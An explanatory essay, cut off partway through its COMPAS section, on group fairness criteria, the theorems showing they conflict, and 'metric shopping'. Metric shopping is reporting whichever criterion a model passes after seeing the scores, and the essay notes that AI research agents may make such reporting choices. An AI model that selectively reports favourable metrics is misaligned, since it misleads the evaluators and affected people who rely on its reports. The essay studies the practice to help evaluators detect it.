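# Choosing among incompatible fairness criteria to report a favourable score, and how evaluators can prevent it

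## Group fairness criteria and how a fairness score is calculated

A group fairness criterion is a formula that compares a predictive model's decisions or scores across groups of people, such as men and women or defendants of different races. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, do well in a job, fall ill or be arrested again. A criterion replaces the vague question of whether a model is fair with something that anyone with the right data can calculate. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, and hardly any model meets them all. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that some of the most natural ones conflict when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, unless the model predicts perfectly. A developer can therefore calculate several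 criteria and report the one that makes the model look best. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, call this metric shopping "inter-metric fairness hacking".

### Scores, decisions and errors

A binary prediction model estimates whether or not a person has, or will have, some property. For example, a lender might use one to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The model usually gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, which should equal the probability of repayment. The lender then chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, and lends to everyone who scores above it. Lowering the threshold approves more applicants who will repay, but also more who will not, so one model can produce many different sets of decisions. Some fairness criteria apply to the score itself, while others apply to the decisions and can change in value when the threshold changes.

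A confusion matrix sorts people into four cells by comparing the model's decisions with what actually happened. True positives (TP) are people the model selected and for whom the outcome occurred, and false positives (FP) are people it selected and for whom the outcome did not occur. False negatives (FN) are people it did not select but for whom the outcome occurred, and true negatives (TN) are people it did not select and for whom the outcome did not occur. The positive outcome is the one the model is meant to predict, whether or not it is desirable. For the lender, it is repayment. For a court predicting re-arrest, it is re-arrest, and selecting someone means labelling them high risk.

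The base rate of a group is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs, whatever the model predicts. Base rates often differ between groups. In the records from Broward County, Florida, that Chouldechova (2017) analysed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants counted as reoffending. These rates measure recorded reoffending, which may differ from actual reoffending. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani point out in *Bias and Fairness* that a study may use a new arrest to stand in for a new crime, and if the police watch one group more closely, the difference in policing affects the base rate.

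Now suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. In A, 50% would repay, and in B, 20% would. A model, Model 1, makes the following decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| True positives: selected, would repay | 400 | 160 |
| False positives: selected, would not repay | 100 | 40 |
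| False negatives: rejected, would have repaid | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives: rejected, would not have repaid | 400 | 760 |

The numbers are invented, and they include what the rejected applicants would have done, which a real lender never finds out. Rodolfa and colleagues describe the same gap in bail decisions, where we can learn whether release was a mistake only for the defendants whom a judge released.

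### Five criteria

Write $Y=1$ when the outcome occurs, $\hat{Y}=1$ when the model selects a person, $S$ for the score and $G$ for the group.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the model to select the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The selection rate is (TP + FP) divided by everyone in the group. Model 1 selects 500 of the 1,000 people in A (50%) and 200 of the 1,000 in B (20%), so it fails demographic parity. This criterion protects access by giving each group a proportional share of the loans. It does not use $Y$, which helps when the recorded outcomes are suspect, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it when the label rests on flawed or biased measurement.

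Demographic parity ignores the outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes an organisation that deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their poor results can justify discrimination later. Hardt and colleagues also note that demographic parity can rule out a perfect model. In the loan example, a model that made no mistakes would select 50% of A and 20% of B, the same gap that Model 1 shows.

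Equalised odds is the alternative that Hardt and colleagues proposed. It compares people whose actual outcome was the same:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

With $y=1$ this equalises the true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), which is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan. With $y=0$ it equalises the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), which is the share of would-be defaulters who get one. The criterion protects people from bearing more of a model's errors because of their group, and a perfect model always satisfies it. Model 1 meets the first condition, with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups (400 of 500 in A and 160 of 200 in B), but fails the second, because its false positive rate is 20% in A (100 of 500) and 5% in B (40 of 800).

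How much that second gap matters depends on what the predictions are used for. In lending, it means that applicants in A who would default get loans four times as often as those in B who would default, and few people in B would consider this their main complaint. If the same table described predictions of re-arrest, people in A who would not be re-arrested would be four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as such people in B. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest focusing on false positives when the intervention is punitive, such as denying bail, and on false negatives when it is assistive, such as providing a food subsidy.

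Equal opportunity keeps only the half of equalised odds that concerns people for whom the outcome occurs:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Equal opportunity requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. It places no requirement on how applicants who would default are treated. Hardt and colleagues present it as a weaker condition that usually reduces accuracy less. Model 1 satisfies equal opportunity, approving 80% of the applicants who would repay in each group.

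Predictive parity reverses the direction of the question. It starts from the people whom the model selected and asks how many of them have the outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

This share, TP / (TP + FP), is the model's precision, or positive predictive value. Under predictive parity, an approved applicant from A is as likely to repay as an approved applicant from B, so approval means the same in both groups. Model 1 meets this criterion too, because 400 of the 500 people selected in A would repay, as would 160 of the 200 selected in B, which is 80% in each group. Precision is easy to confuse with the true positive rate, which divides TP by the number of people who have the outcome rather than the number selected. The two are equal here only because Model 1 selects exactly as many people in each group as would repay.

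Calibration within groups applies to the score, before anyone sets a threshold. Among people with a score of $s$, a share $s$ must have the outcome, in every group $g$:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g) = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } g$$

Calibration within groups requires that if 100 people in A and 100 in B receive a score of 0.7, about 70 in each group repay. Calibration over the whole population does not guarantee this. Suppose that 100 people in each group score 0.5, and that 60 of those in A repay but only 40 of those in B. Half of the 200 repay, so the score is calibrated overall, but it is too low for A and too high for B. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 0.5 stands for different probabilities in different groups, whoever uses the score has an incentive to treat people with identical scores differently because of their group. Chouldechova uses a slightly weaker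 definition, which requires only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups, not that this frequency equal the score.

Predictive parity is the counterpart of calibration for yes/no decisions. Both criteria compare how often the outcome occurs among people in different groups who received the same model output. A yes/no decision is in effect a score with two values, and Chouldechova notes that a two-valued score that is well calibrated also satisfies predictive parity. However, a model can satisfy predictive parity without being well calibrated, as Model 1 does. Its approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, but 20% of the rejected applicants in A would have repaid (100 of 500), compared with 5% in B (40 of 800).

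When a score takes many values, calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, as Chouldechova also observes. For example, suppose a score is calibrated in groups A and B, the threshold is 0.5, and every selected applicant scores either 0.6 or 0.9. If four-fifths of those selected in A have the higher score, precision in A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%. If only one-fifth of those selected in B have it, precision in B is 66%. The decisions therefore violate predictive parity even though the score is calibrated in both groups, so showing that one criterion is met does not show that the other is.

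### From group rates to a reported score

A reported fairness score usually consists of a criterion, the groups it compares, the dataset the counts come from, and a tolerance, which is the largest gap that still counts as a pass. The statement "the model is fair" is incomplete as a result because it specifies none of these.

Software does the arithmetic. Fairlearn, an open-source Python package for fairness measurement, takes the recorded outcomes, the model's predictions and each person's group, and calculates the chosen rate for every group. It then reduces those rates to one number. For demographic parity, Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* gives two ways to do so: subtract the lowest group's selection rate from the highest, or divide the lowest by the highest. A perfect score is 0 on the difference and 1 on the ratio. With more than two groups, only the two extremes affect the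 result. The same two operations work for any other rate, and for Model 1 they give:

| Criterion | Rate | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 0.40 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| Equalised odds | True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| | False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 0.25 |
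| Predictive parity | Precision | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 1.00 |

Calibration is missing because checking it requires the underlying scores, and the counts record only decisions. Model 1's worst gap is in selection rates when gaps are measured as differences, but in false positive rates when they are measured as ratios.

A tolerance is needed because exact equality almost never occurs in real data. The best-known example is the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Under this rule, a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Model 1's ratio of 0.40 is half the 0.80 threshold. The rule doesn't cover false positive rates or precision, and other criteria have no tolerance of comparable standing, so the person who reports the score often sets one.

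A fairness score is also subject to sampling error. If the applicants in the example were a random sample from a larger population, the zero gap in true positive rates would be an estimate based on the 500 applicants in A and 200 in B who would repay. The usual 95% margin of error would be about 6.6 percentage points in either direction, so the true gap could easily be five points. Meding and Hagendorff recommend confidence intervals for this reason, and find that very few studies include them.

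### Developers, research agents and evaluators

The model's developer normally produces the first fairness score. An evaluator, such as a regulator, auditor, customer or journal reviewer, must then judge how far to trust the score, often without having seen the calculations.

A research agent, an AI system that plans, runs and writes up experiments with little human input, can do much of the developer's work. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, call such programs AI scientist systems and divide their work into four stages: generating a hypothesis, executing experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. The user describes the task in a prompt, which may name the datasets and evaluation criteria. The agent decides whatever the prompt leaves open. For example, a user could ask for a lending model and a report on its fairness without mentioning any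 of the five criteria.

Luo and colleagues list The AI Scientist v2 as fully automated from hypothesis to written paper, while two other systems, Carl and Zochi, need a human expert to verify their output at three checkpoints. By 2025, papers from all three had passed peer review at artificial intelligence venues, with differing degrees of human involvement.

Statisticians have long known a version of the evaluator's problem as p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result, sometimes with no intention to deceive. Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated researchers who could test up to ten unrelated outcome measures for an effect that did not exist. The share who found a "significant" effect rose from the nominal 5% to roughly 40%.

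## Why calibration, equalised odds and demographic parity conflict

The conflict between fairness criteria comes from arithmetic, and no improvement in the model short of perfect prediction removes it. Once a group's base rate is fixed, its selection rate, error rates and precision cannot vary independently, because they are all calculated from the same four counts of true and false positives and negatives. If two groups have different base rates, making some of these rates equal forces others to differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers studying educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s. The question returned in 2016 with the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts.

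In the proofs below, each group has base rate $p$, selection rate $q$, true and false positive rates TPR and FPR, and precision PPV.

### Demographic parity with equalised odds

A model selects a share TPR of the people who have the outcome and a share FPR of those who do not. Its selection rate in a group is therefore

$$q = p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + p\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

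Under equalised odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

$$q_A - q_B = (p_A - p_B)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero. Because the base rates differ, TPR must then equal FPR. Such a model approves would-be defaulters at the same rate as would-be repayers, so it is no better than random selection at telling them apart.

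For example, take the loan applicants from the previous section, of whom 50% in group A and 20% in group B would repay. Suppose a new model, Model 2, has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups. It meets equalised odds but selects 50% of A and only 32% of B. This 18-point gap is the 30-point gap in base rates multiplied by 0.6, the difference between TPR and FPR. A more informative model would have a larger gap, up to 30 points for a perfect one.

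### Demographic parity with calibration

For yes/no decisions, the full counterpart of calibration is predictive parity plus the same condition for rejected people, who must also have the outcome equally often in both groups. The share of rejected people who have the outcome is the false omission rate (FOR). Everyone is either selected or rejected, so

$$p = q\,\text{PPV} + (1-q)\,\text{FOR}$$

If $q$, PPV and FOR are all equal across groups, the right side is the same for each group, so the base rates must be equal too. Even a lottery that selects the same share of each group has unequal precision when base rates differ, because its precision in each group is that group's base rate.

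If a score is calibrated within each group, its average in each group equals that group's base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore have different average scores, so they cannot have the same distribution of scores, which demographic parity requires.

Equal precision alone is a weaker requirement, and it can coexist with demographic parity. Suppose Model 3 approves 200 applicants from each group, and 160 of each 200 would repay. It selects 20% of each group with 80% precision, so it meets both criteria. The difference in base rates appears among the rejected applicants, of whom 42.5% in A would have repaid (340 of 800), compared with 5% in B (40 of 800). An applicant who would repay has a 32% chance of getting a loan in A and an 80% chance in B.

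### Equalised odds with calibration

Chouldechova derived an identity that links precision to the error rates. In a group of $N$ people there are $Np\,\text{TPR}$ true positives and $N(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$ false positives. Precision determines the ratio of false to true positives, which is $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. At 80% precision, for instance, there is one false positive for every four true positives. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

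$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

Model 1 from the previous section has a precision and a TPR of 80% in both groups. The identity gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in B, which matches the table of its decisions. Only the first factor, the odds of repayment, differs between the groups. These odds are four times as high in A as in B, so Model 1's FPR is too. Moving the threshold cannot change that ratio as long as precision and TPR stay equal across the groups.

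Matsui Smola and Smola state the exact exceptions to the identity. When base rates differ, a model can satisfy both equalised odds and equal precision only if it has no true positives or no false positives. As an example of the second case, suppose that Model 4 approves only applicants who are certain to repay, and approves 40% of those who would repay in each group. Its TPR is 40%, its FPR is 0% and its precision is 100% in both groups. However, its false omission rate, the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid, is 37.5% in A and 13% in B, so a rejection is weaker evidence of default in A. Only a model that is right about everybody or wrong about everybody can also have equal false omission rates.

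The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues covers scores, and its proof is also short. Take all the people in a group who received the same score. If the score is calibrated, their scores add up to the number of them who have the outcome. Adding over all scores, the group's total score equals its total number of people with the outcome. Now let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

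$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \quad\text{or}\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

Kleinberg and colleagues require $x$, the average score of would-be defaulters in the loan example, to be the same in both groups, and likewise $y$, the average score of would-be repayers. They call these conditions balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class. Calibration implies $x = 1-y$ in A and $x = (1-y)/4$ in B. If would-be repayers averaged 0.7 in both groups, would-be defaulters would have to average 0.3 in A and 0.075 in B. The same $x$ and $y$ satisfy both equations only if $y=1$ and $x=0$, so everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and the conflict would disappear.

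Perfect prediction and equal base rates are therefore the only two exceptions, and this holds for any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions, but don't guarantee that a given score meets them. The solution that always works in that case is to give everybody the same score, which doesn't help a lender distinguish between applicants.

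For equalised odds, the theorem requires only that average scores match, and for calibration, only that each group's average score equals its base rate. Matsui Smola and Smola credit Stewart and colleagues (2024) with weakening the calibration condition further, so that the average score may differ from the base rate if it differs by the same amount in both groups. Under Chouldechova's looser definition of calibration, a score must mean the same in both groups but need not be a probability. This definition calls for a stronger equalised odds assumption, and the proof by Matsui Smola and Smola assumes that people with the same outcome have the same full distribution of scores in both groups.

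### Can a model meet any two of the three?

In their full forms, calibration, equalised odds and demographic parity each conflict with the other two. A common summary of these results, that a model can satisfy any two of the criteria but not all three, is therefore wrong. Matsui Smola and Smola prove all three conflicts for scores. When base rates differ, a score that meets demographic parity and equalised odds carries no information about the outcome, only a perfect score meets equalised odds and calibration, and no score meets demographic parity and calibration.

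The summary works better for the narrower criteria that developers often report. By Chouldechova's identity, a model can usually equalise two of TPR, FPR and precision while the third differs. A model can also satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity (equal TPR). *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) gives the example of a school that wants to select students for tutoring evenly from two groups, without missing a larger share of those who need help in one group than in the other. In the loan example, a model could select half of each group with a TPR of 80% in both, but its FPR would then be 20% in A and 42.5% in B.

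The table gives the rates for the four models, with group A first and group B second:

| Rate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% / 20% | 50% / 32% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 8% |
| True positive rate | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 32% / 80% | 40% / 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% / 5% | 20% / 20% | 8% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| Precision | 80% / 80% | 80% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 100% / 100% |
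| False omission rate | 20% / 5% | 20% / 6% | 42.5% / 5% | 37.5% / 13% |

Another way to report two apparently incompatible criteria truthfully is to apply them to different things, such as a model's scores and its decisions. Suppose Model 2 scores the people it selects in A at 0.8 and those it rejects at 0.2, while in B the two scores are 0.5 and about 0.06. Each score equals the share of those people who would repay, so the scores are calibrated within groups. A lender who approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5 makes exactly Model 2's decisions, which meet equalised odds.

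This does not contradict the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because their balance conditions compare scores rather than decisions. Applicants who would repay score 0.68 on average in A and 0.41 in B. Precision also differs, since 80% of approved applicants would repay in A and 50% in B. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) reports that Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) worked out the conditions under which calibrated scores can produce decisions with equal error rates. So a report that claims both calibration and equalised odds may well be accurate, but the reader needs to know which claim is about the score and which is about the decisions.

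Passing a longer list of criteria would not settle whether the model is fair, either. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that if the data of two groups differ in distribution, then for any finite list of satisfied criteria there is another that fails, even when base rates are equal. The theorem guarantees only that such a criterion exists, and the remaining difference between the groups may be tiny. On the COMPAS data, the difference became too small to measure after only two criteria were satisfied, but these were the best two that could be computed from the data, not familiar ones such as equal error rates.

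### What changes when approximate equality is enough

The more useful question in practice is how much the theorems rule out when small gaps are allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their result. If a score meets their three conditions to within a relative error $\varepsilon$, then either the base rates are within $f(\varepsilon)$ of each other or the average score of people with the outcome is at least $1-f(\varepsilon)$ in each group, where

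$$f(\varepsilon)=\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\!\left(1,\;3\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\tfrac{3}{4}\right)$$

An error of 1% gives $f = 0.105$, which is a real restriction. An error of 5% gives an $f$ of about 0.32, which exceeds the 0.30 gap between the loan applicants' base rates, so the theorem places no restriction on their case.

Matsui Smola and Smola give bounds that grow in proportion to the tolerance, and these are more informative. For demographic parity with equalised odds, the bound for yes/no decisions is

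$$|\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}| \le \frac{\text{gap in selection rates} + \text{larger gap in TPR or FPR}}{\text{gap in base rates}}$$

If every gap between groups may be at most 5 percentage points, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 10/30, or 33 points, in the loan example. In Model 1, the difference is 60 points in A and 75 in B, so a model within the tolerance would have to be far less informative. If base rates differed by 12 points, as in the Broward County records, the limit would be 83 points, and a model as informative as Model 1 would stay within it.

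The bound for equalised odds with calibration limits a score's average error, which is the average distance between people's scores and their outcomes (1 or 0). Suppose a score is calibrated, and the average scores of people with the same outcome differ by at most 0.05 between the groups. In the loan example, its average error can then be at most 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, in each group. The scores behind Model 2 have an average error of 0.32 in group A, so a score that met the 0.05 tolerance would have to predict much better.

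Demographic parity and calibration are the hardest pair to reconcile, because better prediction doesn't help. The gap in average scores and the difference between the groups' calibration errors must add up to at least the gap in base rates. The loan applicants' base rates differ by 30 points, so no model can come close to meeting both criteria.

Matsui Smola and Smola also tested their bound for demographic parity with equalised odds on COMPAS and on income datasets from two US sources. They trained three kinds of model designed to hide group membership from later predictions. No result exceeded the bound, and most fell well below it, so these methods lost more predictive power than the conflict required. Setting separate, partly random thresholds for each group did reach the bound. With exactly equal error rates, this approach kept as much predictive power in the harder-to-predict group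 as any threshold on the same score could achieve there, but it reduced predictive power in the easier-to-predict group.

Bell and colleagues are the most optimistic about approximate fairness. They argue that practitioners usually accept small gaps between groups, and they counted the combinations of rates that become possible if FPR, the false negative rate (1 − TPR) and precision need only be close. On a grid of possible values, the number of combinations rose from 3,640 with no gap allowed to 199,314 with gaps of up to 10 points. These counts depend on the grid, so they are mainly useful for comparison. When gaps of up to 5 points were allowed, they found solutions for base rates up to 10 points apart, and in some cases up to 20. Solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50%.

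They also replaced precision with accuracy, the share of people whom a model classifies correctly, because this produces an exact formula. If each gap may be at most $\gamma$ and the base rates differ by $\Delta p$, the share of all pairs of FPR and false negative rate that can satisfy the conditions is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{\Delta p} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{(\Delta p)^2}$$

For the loan applicants and a 5-point tolerance, this comes to 56%. That is less generous than it sounds, because the formula counts every pair of error rates equally, including those of useless models. The solutions include a coin toss, with both error rates at 50%.

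Bell and colleagues then tested real data from five sources, including Ukrainian school examinations, Taiwanese loans and the American Community Survey. For each dataset and sensitive attribute, they checked whether a model could select a set of people while keeping the three gaps small, with precision capped at 70%. Only 3 of the 32 combinations had no such set at any of the selection sizes they tried. The size of the gap in base rates did not alone determine whether a set existed. For long travel times to work, compared by race, base rates differed by up to 20.6 points, yet sets existed when the model selected between 5% and 55% of people. For the Ukrainian-language examination, compared by sex, no set existed although the gap was only 6.4 points, with base rates of 4% and 11%, far from 50%.

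The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears because the search used the true outcomes to choose whom to select. It shows that a fair selection exists, but Bell and colleagues leave open whether anyone could train a model to find it from the information available beforehand. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) nevertheless takes a similarly optimistic view, citing tests on 18 real-world datasets as evidence that the impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice. I think the bounds and these experiments are compatible, because a model can approximately satisfy several criteria with little sacrifice when base rates are close, while a gap like the one in the loan example still leaves the developer to choose among criteria.

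An institution might also change the base rates. Penn and Patty consider decisions that people can anticipate, such as an audit that encourages taxpayers to comply. In their model, the institution first equalises TPR and FPR, then adjusts the size of the rewards or penalties until both groups comply equally often. The base rates are then equal, so equalised odds and predictive parity can both hold. However, two people who receive the same decision may face different fines because they belong to different groups. The method also requires that people can control the outcome and that the institution can set the consequences.

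### How the tolerance determines which criteria a model passes

Whether a model passes a criterion also depends on the tolerance. With a 5-point tolerance, Model 1 passes equal opportunity and predictive parity. With a 15-point tolerance, it also passes equalised odds, and with a 30-point tolerance, it passes demographic parity as well.

How demanding a given tolerance is also depends on how many people the model selects. Suppose that the lender runs short of money and funds only one in four of the applicants whom Model 1 approves, chosen at random. On average, 125 people in A would get loans, of whom 100 would repay, and 50 people in B, of whom 40 would repay. Precision is still 80% in both groups and TPR is now 20% in both. But the selection rates are 12.5% and 5%, and the FPRs are 5% and 1.25%, so the gaps have shrunk from 30 and 15 points to 7.5 and 3.75. The number of criteria passed,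 out of the four that apply to decisions, is as follows:

| Largest gap allowed | Model 1 | One in four of Model 1's approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | 2 |
| 5 points | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 | 4 |
| 15 points | 3 | 4 |
| 30 points | 4 | 4 |

The lottery has not made the lender's treatment of the two groups more equal in relative terms, so the lender is no closer to meeting a tolerance expressed as a ratio. Applicants in A are still two and a half times as likely to get a loan as those in B (a selection-rate ratio of 0.40), and would-be defaulters in A are still four times as likely to get one as those in B (an FPR ratio of 0.25). Bell and colleagues found that selecting fewer people often makes it easier to satisfy several criteria, which they attribute to higher precision. Some of that benefit may instead come from measuring gaps as differences between small numbers.

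Bell and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance in advance, in consultation with the people affected and experts in the field. A developer who sets it after calculating the gaps can make a model pass more criteria without changing the model. For the lender who funds one in four approvals, raising the tolerance from 5 points to 10 changes the result from failing demographic parity to passing every criterion in the table.

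## Choosing the criterion after seeing the scores

A developer who can set the tolerance after calculating the gaps can also choose the criterion at that point. In this practice, called metric shopping, the developer calculates several criteria, sees which ones the model meets, reports one of those, and leaves out the rest. The model and the data stay the same, and every number in the final report can be correct.

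### One lender and three models

Suppose the lender's developer tests Model 1 with a package such as Fairlearn and sees that it fails demographic parity and equalised odds but meets equal opportunity and predictive parity. The developer then reports only that the model satisfies predictive parity, an established fairness criterion. The report is true, but readers do not learn that applicants in group A are two and a half times as likely to get a loan as those in group B. They also cannot tell whether the developer chose predictive parity before or after seeing the results.

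The same developer could report a favourable result for quite different models. Model 2, from the previous section, meets equalised odds. A new one, Model 5, approves 500 people in each group. In A, 400 of them would repay and 100 would default, while in B, 190 would repay and 310 would default. The table gives group A first and group B second:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
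| Approved, would repay | 400 / 160 | 400 / 160 | 400 / 190 |
| Approved, would default | 100 / 40 | 100 / 160 | 100 / 310 |
| Selection rate | 50% / 20% | 50% / 32% | 50% / 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 95% |
| False positive rate | 20% / 5% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 39% |
| Precision | 80% / 80% | 80% / 50% | 80% / 38% |
| Criterion to report | Predictive parity | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |

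All three models have the same results in group A and differ only in group B, yet a developer could call each of them fair. The lender may also have picked the model for reasons other than fairness. Of the loans that Model 1 approves, 20% would end in default, compared with 32% for Model 2 and 41% for Model 5. A lender could choose Model 1 only to limit its losses and afterwards look for a fairness criterion that the model meets. The report would then make it seem that fairness had guided the choice.

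Critics can also use metric shopping to make a model look unfair. A critic of Model 1, for example, could report the selection rates and omit the precision. Meding and Hagendorff distinguish this from ordinary p-hacking, where researchers want a significant result. In a fairness analysis, a company may hope to find no gap while its critics hope to find one.

### How a choice of criteria raises the chance of a pass

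Suppose that a developer tests five criteria, that the model has a 30% chance of passing each, and that the five results are independent. The model fails all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one pass is

$$1-(1-0.3)^5 \approx 0.83$$

A developer who fixed one criterion beforehand would have a 30% chance of passing. With 12 independent criteria, the chance of passing at least one would be nearly 99%. A critic looking for a failure has an even easier task, since the chance that the model fails at least one of five criteria is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%.

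The 30% is invented, and real criteria are not independent, because the ones that apply to decisions are all calculated from the same four counts. Some kinds of dependence lower the chance of passing at least one criterion. For example, a model that passes equalised odds also passes equal opportunity at the same tolerance, so testing equalised odds as well does not raise that chance. With only four independent criteria, the chance is 76%.

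Conflict between criteria can make it easier to find one that a model passes, even though it prevents the model from passing all of them. If a model has a 30% chance of passing each of two criteria but can never pass both, it has a 60% chance of passing at least one, compared with 51% if the results were independent.

*Fair Enough* (2021) compared the conclusions that different fairness metrics gave about the same real data and found a median agreement of 62%. The metrics fell into a few clusters, and those within a cluster agreed on every dataset. A developer therefore gains little by trying several metrics from one cluster, but may get a much more favourable score by switching to a metric from another.

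*Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021) found that correlations between metrics changed with both the dataset and the type of model, so evaluators cannot apply one standard correction to every report. The correlations were generally weaker for neural networks than for linear models, which suggests that more flexible models leave more room for metric shopping.

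The number of named metrics does not measure how many distinct chances a developer has to get a favourable score. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* identified 63 metrics for medical prediction alone, but noted that so many definitions can lead to redundancy and overlap.

### Twelve metrics applied to the same predictions

Meding and Hagendorff (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2024) tested how far the choice of metric alone can change a conclusion. They first simulated an algorithm that was right 75% of the time in two randomly formed groups. They calculated 12 metrics, with confidence intervals widened to account for the 12 comparisons. Some metrics favoured one group and some the other, but none showed a significant difference, which was the correct result.

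They then introduced a very large accuracy gap of 0.7 between the groups. Several metrics showed a significant bias against the less accurately predicted group, but average odds, base rates and demographic parity did not.

These three can miss such a gap. Suppose that half of each group has the outcome, and that the algorithm correctly classifies 90% of people in one group and 20% in the other, whether or not they have the outcome. The true positive rates are then 90% and 20%, and the false positive rates are 10% and 80%. Average odds is the mean of the two differences between the groups, which are 70 points in opposite directions, so it is zero. Demographic parity also holds, because the algorithm selects half of each group. Base rates describe the people rather than the algorithm, so prediction errors don't change them.

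The average odds result also shows that a metric's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Equalised odds requires both differences to be zero, and this algorithm violates it about as badly as possible. A developer who reported the perfect average odds score could easily lead readers to think the algorithm satisfied equalised odds.

Meding and Hagendorff also used real records from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US dataset on patients' use of medical care. They trained a standard logistic regression model on 138 features to predict how much care patients would use, and its predictions were correct for 86.4% of people in the test data. When they compared patients by race, 4 of the 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and 8 indicated bias against Black people. When they compared widowed people with everyone else, 2 metrics indicated bias against widowed people and 10 indicated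 bias against everyone else.

These counts show that an engineer could support either conclusion, but they are little help in deciding which one is right. Because 4 and 8 add up to all 12 metrics, the counts seem to record only the direction of each gap, and some gaps may be too small to distinguish from zero. The metrics also overlap. For example, the false positive rate and the true negative rate always add up to 100%, so a gap in one is an equal and opposite gap in the other. The eight-to-four majority could therefore change if someone added or removed a near-duplicate metric.

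### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

The best-known public argument over fairness criteria began in May 2016, when the US news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS. This commercial tool gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. For the comparison of errors, they used 7,214 people, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and combined medium and high scores as "higher risk". The counts they published give the following rates:

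| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% | ProPublica |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% | ProPublica |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% | Northpointe |

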